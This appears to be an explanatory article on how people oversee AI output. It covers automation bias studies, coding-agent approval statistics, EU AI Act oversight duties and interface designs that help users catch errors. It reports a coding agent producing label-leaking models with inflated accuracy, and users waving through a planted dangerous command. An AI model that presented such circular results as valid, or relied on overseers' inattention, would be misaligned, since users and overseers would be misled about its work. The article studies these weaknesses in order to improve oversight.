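An AI-drafted discharge letter might give too high a dose of a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys. A trainee reviewing it may suspect nothing, because the letter reads well. If he is uneasy, he may check the dates and overlook the dose, or look at the dose without knowing what it should be. Even if he knows the right dose, he may assume that the AI's figure reflects something he missed. A specialist knows which doses need checking and what this one should be. But she may have no more time than the trainee, and if the last 200 drafts were fine, she may have stopped reading them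 closely.

A reviewer's chance of correcting an error is the product of her chances of completing each step, assuming she completed the previous ones. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewer | Suspects an error | Finds it | Knows the correction | Makes the correction | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 6% |
| Alert expert | 70% | 80% | 95% | 90% | 48% |
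| Expert who has come to trust the tool | 20% | 80% | 95% | 90% | 14% |

The two experts know equally much, but the trusting one corrects less than a third as many errors because she seldom starts looking.

### A model that had already seen the answer

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) chose a task on which an AI agent's usual solution looks impressive but is worthless. They recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. All used the same coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. A major American company had used this exercise to hire data scientists, who had several days to do it without AI.

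The dataset described people's working patterns but, as noted in the instructions, did not record who had left. Participants therefore had to invent a substitute for the missing record and explain what conclusions their results could support. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it made a mistake called label leakage.

In machine learning, a model uses facts called predictors to predict an answer called the label. Label leakage means that the predictors already contain the label. This would happen if an agent counted anyone who works under 35 hours a week as having left, then trained a model that uses weekly hours to predict who has left.

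| Employee | Weekly hours | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Ben | 33 | Left | Left | Left |
| Chloe | 41 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Dev | 45 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The model matches every label because it has learned to reproduce the 35-hour rule. It is right about only two of the four employees, but nobody could see this from the dataset, which lacks the last column. The reported accuracy of the agent's own solutions was about 90% or more. To notice the error, a reviewer would have to find that figure suspiciously high, then trace how the agent had made the label.

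With several months of data, a sounder method would be to count people whose activity stopped for good in June as having left, and predict this from their winter activity. The label would still be a guess, since some of those people might be on long leave, but it would give the model something to predict.

Eleven of the 20 participants submitted notebooks (documents combining code, results and commentary) with label leakage, and none of them noticed. Five of the other nine had not trained a model, so the mistake affected 11 of the 15 notebooks in which it was possible.

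Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-reported experience and confidence in data science. After the task, the researchers asked whether participants understood what they had made.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain the predictors in their model | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
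| Recognised the problem of circularity in their model | 2 | 0 |
| Could not say whether the dataset recorded who had left | 3 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| Average score for a valid method | 59% | 50% |
| Finished a working program with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

The two experts who recognised the circularity were data scientists, and neither had submitted a leaking notebook. Their knowledge seems to have helped them avoid the mistake while building the model. No expert or novice found the mistake in their own finished notebook.

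Even among the experts, three of the eight scored zero for understanding. One of them had handed the work to three subagents (helper programs that the main agent starts) and ran out of time to review the result. No novice scored above 60%. The difference between the experts' and novices' averages is large, but the experts' scores varied so much that it could be due to chance, according to a rough calculation from the published figures.

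How closely people directed the agent correlated more strongly with their understanding (0.73). The four participants who questioned the agent's method when reviewing its work were all experts. They explored the data first and gave the agent smaller jobs. Novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted what came back. One designer sent only two prompts, the second to ask whether the prototype met all the requirements. The designer's notebook was complete, but their understanding score was zero.

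The seven participants with high understanding scores completed an average of 30% of the task, compared with 76% for the 11 with low scores. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers asked people only about the parts they had built, and a short notebook is easier to explain than a long one. The time limit also forced participants to choose between understanding their work and finishing it, a choice that someone with a week would not face.

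Asking an AI to check the work did not solve the problem. One novice had agents criticise each other's work, and the designer asked the agent to check its own, but both submitted complete notebooks without catching the leakage. The researchers also used a different language model to help grade the notebooks. They had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the validity of the models, where it sometimes missed the leakage.

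Participants also reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed notebook without AI. They were fairly good at spotting mistakes stated openly in the text. For example, 70% objected to leaving non-users of a tool out of an analysis of who adopts it. They were much worse at comparing claims with evidence. The notebook reported correlations of about −0.005, practically no relationship, but its commentary explained what a negative relationship would mean. Nobody caught this.

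Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their notebooks afterwards, but their notebooks were no better. Trust is hard to separate from expertise here because seven of the eight experts also counted as trusting, so the study provides almost no evidence about how sceptical experts work. Ma and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating", which is fair for a study of 20 people from one company doing one task.

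Novices who hand over the work may also miss practice at finding errors, as the programmers who learned Trio with AI did.

### Experience helps radiologists, but only partly

Experiments on advice-taking have found that experienced people sometimes resist wrong advice better than less experienced people do. One of the clearest contrasts comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. For each scan, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

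| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 scans with wrong suggestions, a typical very experienced radiologist would rate between five and six correctly, and an inexperienced one between two and three. When the suggestions were right, the groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI gets right could therefore conclude that experience hardly matters.

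The radiologists saw simulated AI suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often or make more obvious mistakes. Still, the very experienced radiologists, working in their own specialty with the scans in front of them, rated more than half of the misleading cases incorrectly.

### Trained doctors with a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan that tested whether training doctors in AI protects them from its mistakes. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In summer 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references.

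The researchers randomly gave half the physicians ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
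| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

The scores cover all six cases, so they understate the harm in the three where the AI's answer contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the adjusted loss in reasoning score on the three with errors was about 28 points. Some physicians never looked at the AI's answer, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

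Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. No group worked without AI, so the trial also can't show how many of these cases the physicians would have diagnosed correctly on their own. GPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters less here than it would in a test of how often AI is wrong, because the researchers planted the errors.

In some research, doctors are harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which wrong AI advice made laypeople less accurate but left physicians' accuracy steady. It also reports that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. Medical knowledge can therefore protect against bad advice, but how well probably depends on the case and on whether the doctor has already formed an opinion.

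### Teachers and harsh marks

Reviewers may only partly correct a mistake even when they have everything they need to correct it fully. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review a student's work with a deliberately wrong score. The work was identical, but the researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether they attributed it to a person or an AI.

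The participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Silicon Canals describes an exercise in which four of five parts had ticks, so the score should have been eight points, but it was five. A teacher could find the error by adding up the marks on the screen.

Goulas and his co-authors found that when the original score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark if they thought the score came from an AI rather than a colleague. For example, if the correct mark were eight and teachers raised a colleague's five to a seven on average, they would raise an AI's five to only about 6.8. When the original score was too lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference.

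So the teachers did not defer to everything an AI produced. The researchers found that teachers credited the AI with more ability and responsibility when the score was harsh, which accounted for over half the effect. Perhaps they assumed that a harsh AI score reflected a fault they had missed. The role of the teachers' opinions of the AI is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not those opinions.

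*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers' stated distrust of AI did not stop them from accepting grades that were too harsh. The experiment did not compare them with people who had never marked schoolwork, so it can't show whether their expertise reduced the effect.

### When a wrong label seems to come true

In most experiments on AI advice, people never learn whether the advice was right. At work, they may see the results of their decisions and could use those results to find the AI's mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would do this.

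Two online experiments involved 105 and 118 doctors, who averaged 13 and 11 years' experience respectively. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The AI's classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

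| | First experiment: effective drug | Second experiment: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
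| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions made the AI's false classification look true. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them received the drug. To discover the AI's mistake, a doctor would have to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered equally often in both groups.

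In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, yet a typical doctor would see about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and only eight in the other, again because she had treated more patients in the first group. To see that the drug was useless, she would have to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But by following the AI's classification, she had left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave her less evidence for testing that classification.

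In the first experiment, the doctors' general attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how they used the drug. Earlier experiments by the same team found the same pattern among ordinary internet users. The team did not test doctors and laypeople side by side, so the results don't show which group was more easily misled.

The experiments can't show how much of the doctors' overall belief in the useless drug came from the AI, because every patient had an AI classification and people often overestimate useless treatments when many patients recover anyway. But the classification explains the difference of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, since nothing else distinguished them.

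The task also gave doctors little chance to use their medical knowledge, because the disease was fictitious and there were no symptoms or medical histories to consult. Vinas and colleagues point out that the doctors may have assumed the AI had already been validated, and that doctors with research training might do better. Medical expertise seems to offer little protection against AI errors when reviewers need a different skill, in this case weighing evidence about cause and effect.

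### Supervising a coding agent

An agent can act before its user has seen any finished work, so many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Users may stop reading these requests, in which case the requests provide less supervision than they seem to.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

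Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. If so, experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent but may not be supervising it less.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and its user has ten minutes to supervise it. If she approves every action, she has six seconds for each. If she lets it run, she can spend five minutes on its plan and five on the result, which may give her a better chance of noticing that the plan rests on a false assumption.

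Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but users may also examine them more closely.

In a related experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment, and the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures suggest that people become less watchful as they see more harmless requests, like the trusting expert in the first table.

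The testers were not risking their own projects, so developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic had a reason to stress the weakness of human approval, since it was making an automated check the default instead on most of its subscription plans. But even if developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss most of them.

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, but this doesn't prove that they catch more errors. In a sample of interruptions by users in general, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupted for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supplied context or corrections in only about three turns out of 100. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent longer jobs, which leave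 more time for an interruption in each turn.

A user watching an agent work may also interrupt it too late, for example after it has deleted a database. An approval request stops the agent before it acts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible, so a user who drops routine approvals still has reason to keep them for actions she can't undo.

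The approval and interruption figures concern experience with the tool rather than domain expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to follow and noticed when it mishandled an unusual case.

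When a session had problems, such as errors or failed tests, experts achieved a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while other users did so in 5% to 7%. These comparisons account for the type and estimated value of the work. Most of the overall benefit of expertise appeared between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only a little better than intermediates.

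The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so people who caught mistakes were more likely to be rated as experts. An independent test of users' knowledge before the session would show more clearly how much expertise helps people recover from an agent's errors.

### The duties of human overseers in the EU

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch mistakes in "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark students' work. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

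These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended the EU AI Act, and the Act's new *Article 113* postpones the sections that contain both articles. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices.

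The duties match the steps of checking fairly well. Awareness of automation bias should make overseers more suspicious, training should help them find errors, competence should help them know how to correct them, and authority should make them willing to act. Time is not a separate requirement, although "necessary support" could reasonably include it.

An organisation can appoint qualified, trained people and let them overrule the AI, but the evidence gives less reason to expect that they will catch most of its errors. The physicians in Pakistan had medical degrees and training in evaluating AI output. The Greek teachers could add up the marks and were already wary of AI. None of these experiments tested a full system of oversight under the Act, in which staff might have more time, clearer warnings and experience of the tool's usual mistakes.

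Asking overseers how carefully they check is not a reliable way to test compliance. In the attrition study, seven of the 12 novices said they kept more control in their usual work with AI than they did during the task, and none said they kept less. The different setting may partly explain the gap, but an employer's questionnaire would have the same problem.

Oversight also takes more time per error caught as AI improves. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases and an overseer spends two minutes checking each case, she spends 200 minutes for every error the system makes. If she catches half the errors, each correction takes nearly seven hours of checking. That time may be worth spending when a mistake could lead to a lost job or a wrong diagnosis, but a manager may be tempted to give her less of it.

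Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could therefore assign competent, trained staff without knowing whether they notice half of the errors or one in 20. To find out, it could plant errors among ordinary cases, with safeguards to keep them from affecting anyone, and count how many the staff correct.

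## Fitting assistance to the user's skill

Training doctors to evaluate AI output did not stop its mistakes from misleading them, so some researchers have tried changing the aid instead of training its users. Designers can choose whether an aid gives advice on a case, when the advice appears, what form it takes and what the user must do before accepting it, and the choices that suit a beginner may not suit an expert.

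### Advice on only some cases

An expert who sees advice on every case has to compare it with her own answer each time, even when the two agree. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested whether experts accept more advice when the AI sometimes gives none.

The researchers recruited 600 people online and kept the 455 who passed checks on attention and on understanding the instructions. Each person made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then switch. They never learned whether they had been right.

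The AI advised one group on all eight questions. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions. The researchers chose those two questions at random, so the remaining advice was no better than before. On the last two questions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a good option they had not chosen, and the researchers recorded who switched. They classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest as experts.

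| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice, high perceived expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Accepted advice, everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden (1 to 5), high perceived expertise | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden, everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two kinds of user (p = 0.016). The fall among everyone else could be due to chance.

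Withholding advice some of the time seems to have kept confident users from losing interest in it. Although the advice was good throughout, acceptance among confident users whose first answer was wrong fell from 57% to 41% in the group that always got advice. In the group that sometimes got none, it rose from 61% to 67%.

The researchers' explanation is that weighing advice is tiring, especially for people who already believe in their own answer. They cite a study in which radiologists in two of three departments found an AI tool so demanding that they stopped considering its output. But in the statistical model, this burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points gained among confident users.

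The researchers still explain the effect of abstention mainly through burden, partly because they found almost no other effect in their model. But they estimated a single such effect for all users, so a rise among confident users and a fall among the rest could have cancelled out. Another possible reason is that the AI that always advised sometimes recommended swapping one good option for another, which may have irritated users who were sure of their choice. However, the researchers found no sign that more disagreements led to less acceptance.

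The result gives designers evidence about users' confidence rather than their skill. The "experts" were people who rated themselves highly, and when the researchers used participants' measured accuracy instead, it made no significant difference to the effect of abstention. Higher acceptance of the advice is also not in itself an improvement, because refusing it did no harm when someone had already chosen one of the two good options, which was the case for about three quarters of first answers on the opening questions.

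An exploratory analysis covered only the final questions that people first answered wrongly, where the advice would have helped. On these, abstention multiplied confident users' odds of accepting the advice by about 2.6, but the effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Abstention also improved their final answers relative to everyone else's (p = 0.036). These results are promising, but they are based on two questions each from 115 people.

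Withholding advice also directly reduces how much advice users can accept, and the AI abstained on a quarter of the questions. If the final acceptance rates had applied throughout, abstention would have raised the share of all questions on which confident users accepted advice from 38% to about 40%. For everyone else, it would have lowered that share from 73% to 51%. Withholding advice at random would therefore increase acceptance very little among confident users and reduce it a lot among the rest. A real system would need to withhold advice where it matters least, such as on cases the user almost always gets right.

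Designers could also train AI to focus on information that the person is not already using, as the researcher Alex Moehring suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Moehring said that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. A radiologist may treat an AI's warning about a shadow as a second piece of evidence when both judgments are based on the same shadow. Such training might suit experts well, but a beginner may still need help with the obvious signs.

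### A warning or an answer

An aid can mark a case as important without recommending anything. In a hospital, such an "attention signal" might alert a doctor that a patient's vital signs are getting worse. An "action signal" would also include a diagnosis and a recommended treatment.

In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments, and in the rest, players had no help. This experiment was separate from the 12-week study of chess clubs, which three of the researchers also ran.

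Showing players the best move and giving them a warning both led to better results than no help. Seeing the best move improved that move more than a warning did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed, which Poulidis and colleagues call the "uncharted waters" effect. After a warning, players found better moves themselves and played better afterwards.

Attention signals alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Less experienced players benefited less from attention signals and often needed more explicit help. The 70% is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large either benefit was.

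A warning may help a skilled user more than a novice, because a user who suspects an error still has to find it and know how to correct it. In the earlier invented figures for reviewers, a warning that always made the expert who trusted the tool look for an error would raise the share of errors she corrects from 14% to 68%. The novice's share would rise only from 6% to 20%, because he often can't find the error or doesn't know the right answer.

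Action signals are still useful when there is no time to think. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who must turn at once to avoid a collision, a situation in which even an expert needs the instruction.

### Advice the user can carry through

Players may have struggled after following the AI's move because being told the answer made them think less, or because the move took them into positions they did not understand. The first problem calls for less explicit help, and the second for different advice.

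Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested the second possibility. A chess engine such as Stockfish recommends the move that would be best if the player then continued almost perfectly. A weaker player needs the move that gives the best result when she makes the later moves herself:

best advice = the action with the highest expected result if this user makes the decisions that follow

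Suppose the engine's move wins only if the player finds three difficult follow-up moves, while a simpler move leads to an easier position. The numbers below are invented.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding each difficult move | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of winning after the engine's move | 86% | 22% |
| Chance of winning after the simpler move | 75% | 50% |

The engine's move is right for the expert and wrong for the novice, although it is the stronger move on the board.

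Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online chess games to predict how players of different strengths would continue. Then 20 players played 600 games against a computer, each starting just after one of three moves: a typical human move, Stockfish's choice, or the move the model expected to work best for someone of that player's rating. Nobody received advice during the game, so any difference came from the positions and not from players thinking less after being told what to do.

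Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the model's move than after Stockfish's. The difference in win rate was more than 35 percentage points at the lowest level, and there was no difference among the strongest players.

These gains are much larger than players could expect in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions where the model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. In simulations of randomly chosen positions, the advantage was just over two points for weak players and about 0.3 for strong ones. Stockfish's move becomes the better advice if the aid will also choose most of the later moves, because the user no longer has to follow up alone.

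The same reasoning could apply to work done in several steps. An AI might suggest an elegant server repair that a junior employee could not finish if something unexpected happened. A slower repair that she understands may be better for her, while a veteran could use the first. Narayanan and colleagues tested only chess, where a program can learn from billions of recorded games how players at each skill level continue from a position.

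### A reason before accepting

Designers can also make people think before they accept AI output. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions" that made people wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or decide for themselves before seeing it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

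In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tried a version for writing. Students on a data science course had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, four deliberately flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to also write a brief reason for each decision.

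| | Accept or reject only | Accept or reject with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

Having to give a reason made students reject more flawed suggestions without making them reject more sound ones. Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. In a third group, which could accept all eight suggestions with one choice, 32% did so, compared with 31% who accepted all eight one at a time.

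Many of the students' reasons were shallow. Some accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or repeated the benefits the AI had described. Eighteen rejected the false theory only because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it, reasoning that would lead them to accept an invented theory that supported their argument. Only 14 mentioned that the theory might be untrue.

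Tao and colleagues warn that the requirement may mostly help students who already know the subject. Writing a reason lets a student use her knowledge, but it can't supply knowledge she lacks. The students took part anonymously and the researchers didn't test their knowledge beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether stronger students gained more.

For experts, the main drawback of writing reasons is probably the time it takes. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons typically took about five minutes to decide, compared with two for those who did not, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. With half the suggestions flawed, as in the experiment, avoiding one bad acceptance would take about eight written reasons, or three minutes. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and the effect stayed the same, it would take about 83 reasons and half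 an hour, which might be worthwhile to prevent a wrong drug dose but not a misplaced comma.

A designer could therefore ask users to explain their choices only when a mistake would be serious. Learners have more to gain from explaining ordinary choices too, because doing so can be useful practice. This point about learners rests on research on learning, since Tao and colleagues did not test whether students wrote better proposals afterwards or learned anything that lasted.

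### Two independent judgements

All these designs still depend on someone judging the AI's advice well. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement that avoids this, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets rather than running a live trial. In each, people had judged cases alone, and either the same people or others had judged them with AI advice. The tasks included identifying skin cancer and faked videos, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers took the unaided judgements of every possible pair of people and worked out what the tree would have decided. The data covered more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people.

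The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a combined estimate of 4.45 points. In the five datasets that allowed a comparison by skill, the tree gained 8 points when the first person was a low performer, 3.2 for a middling performer and 1.9 for a high performer.

The advantage came from how the tree settled disagreements. When the AI correctly contradicted someone's first answer, people who saw its advice switched only 34% of the time, while a second person judging the case afresh agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People and AI tend to find the same cases hard, so the second person often repeated the AI's mistake.

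As a result, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the tree would do better overall with any AI that was right more than about 53% of the time, and the AI systems in the data averaged 77%. A hospital worried about a particular kind of AI error might still prefer to give doctors the advice and let them overrule it.

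The earlier example of 100 cases shows why it matters who the second person is. The novice is right in 60 cases, the AI in 80 and the expert in 85, and their errors are unrelated. The novice and the AI agree on 56 cases, and are both right in 48 of those. They disagree on the other 44.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Cases the expert sees |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with AI advice | 75 | 0 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 |
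| Tree, with another novice deciding disagreements | 74 | 0 |
| Tree, with the expert deciding disagreements | 85 | 44 |
| Expert alone | 85 | 100 |
| Selective expert with AI advice | 88 | 100 |

When the expert settles disagreements, the tree matches her accuracy while taking less than half as much of her time. When a second novice settles them, the tree does no better than giving the first novice advice. Berger and colleagues likewise suggest having junior staff judge first and senior staff settle disagreements. In their data, accuracy on a low performer's cases was 17 points higher with a high performer as the second judge than with AI advice, but about one point lower with another low performer.

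This arrangement would let juniors practise without AI on every case. They might also learn from disagreements if someone told them the outcome. But seniors would mostly see disputed cases and could lose practice on ordinary ones.

The comparison also somewhat favors the tree, because it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while people with AI advice worked alone. A fairer test would give both arrangements the same staff time. In the simulation, the second person also judged each case without knowing that anyone had disagreed about it, whereas a senior doctor would probably guess that someone had. The tree also suits only questions with a few possible answers. Two independently written discharge letters will never match, so a hospital would have to break them into separate decisions, such as the dose and the date of the next appointment.

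### Fading help for learners and optional help for experts

A learner's needs change as she improves. In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross used the word "scaffolding" to describe how a tutor handles the parts of a task that a child can't do. Teachers later called the gradual removal of this support "fading". One reason to remove it is the expertise reversal effect, in which explanations that helped trade apprentices at first hindered them after more training.

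For a trainee learning to write discharge letters, an AI aid might fade in four stages:

1. The AI shows a complete letter and explains why it includes each item.
2. The AI drafts the routine parts, and the trainee writes the medication changes and the follow-up plan.
3. The trainee writes the whole letter, and the AI then comments on it.
4. The trainee works alone, and the AI warns her only about dangerous mistakes.

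Research supports some of these stages separately. People learned to write better cover letters from AI-written examples, and novice counsellors improved when they received feedback on their own replies. Neither result shows that the full sequence works, or how long a trainee should spend on each stage.

The system should decide when to remove a learner's hints by testing her without them. In the Turkish school, students using the guided maths tutor improved their practice scores but learned no more than students with only a textbook. Their practice scores would therefore have been a poor guide to when to remove the hints.

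An expert doesn't need to go through these stages. Her aid could stay closed until she opens it and offer feedback once she has finished. The medical educators who tried CaseMaster preferred this kind of feedback to drafts. Making the help optional lets her skip it when reading it isn't worth the effort.

An experienced clinician can't ask for help with a problem she hasn't noticed, so the aid should warn her about the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys even if she hasn't opened it. Such warnings need to be rare, or she will stop reading them closely. Learners need more limits on optional help. Chess-club members who could ask to see the best move whenever they liked improved less than half as much as those who could not.

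### The problem of estimating skill

To fit help to users' skill, the paper on the abstention experiment suggests asking new users a few questions about their expertise. This makes sense for predicting who will tire of constant advice, because that depended on confidence. But it is a poor way to decide who needs advice, because someone who wrongly thinks he is an expert would get less help and might never discover his mistake.

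Confidence and skill may have opposite effects on whether people take advice. Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* describes a study of chess players by Renaud Foucart and Maya Jalloul in which the most skilled players were the most likely to follow expert suggestions that would benefit them. Weaker players lost more by sticking to their own ideas. A system that treated all experienced people as reluctant to take advice would misjudge players like the strongest in this study.

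Chess is also unusual because it rates players by their results. Even with those ratings, Narayanan and colleagues' model predicted a similar advantage for players at every level in the positions it selected. The real advantage was much larger for the weakest players and absent for the strongest. Most workplaces have no such ratings, and one rating per person would not be enough. A surgeon may be an expert on knees and close to a novice on blood thinners, so the system would need to estimate the surgeon's skill for each kind of case.

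The obvious way to measure a user's skill is to record how they do without the AI, but this takes many cases. If someone gets 17 out of 20 right, the estimate of her accuracy is 85%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 200 cases, the margin is about five points. A specialist who wrote 40 letters a week and did one in 20 without help, for someone else to check, would need almost two years to reach 200, and her skill might change in that time. A set of test cases would be quicker.

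Because these estimates are rough, a system will sometimes give people the wrong kind of help. If it treats an expert as a novice, it mostly wastes her time and may lead her to ignore the aid, whereas a novice mistaken for an expert is left with a warning he can't act on. When a mistake could cause serious harm, it is safer to offer more help than the user seems to need and let the user close it.

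Letting experts opt out creates another difficulty. A specialist who lets the AI write her letters may lose the skill, as the Theory of Technology Dominance predicts, so she should regularly write a few herself before seeing the AI's version. A specialist who ignores the AI's drafts keeps practising, but she should regularly read a few in case they have become better than hers. An employer who makes the aid optional would have to require both the writing and the reading, and set aside time for them.
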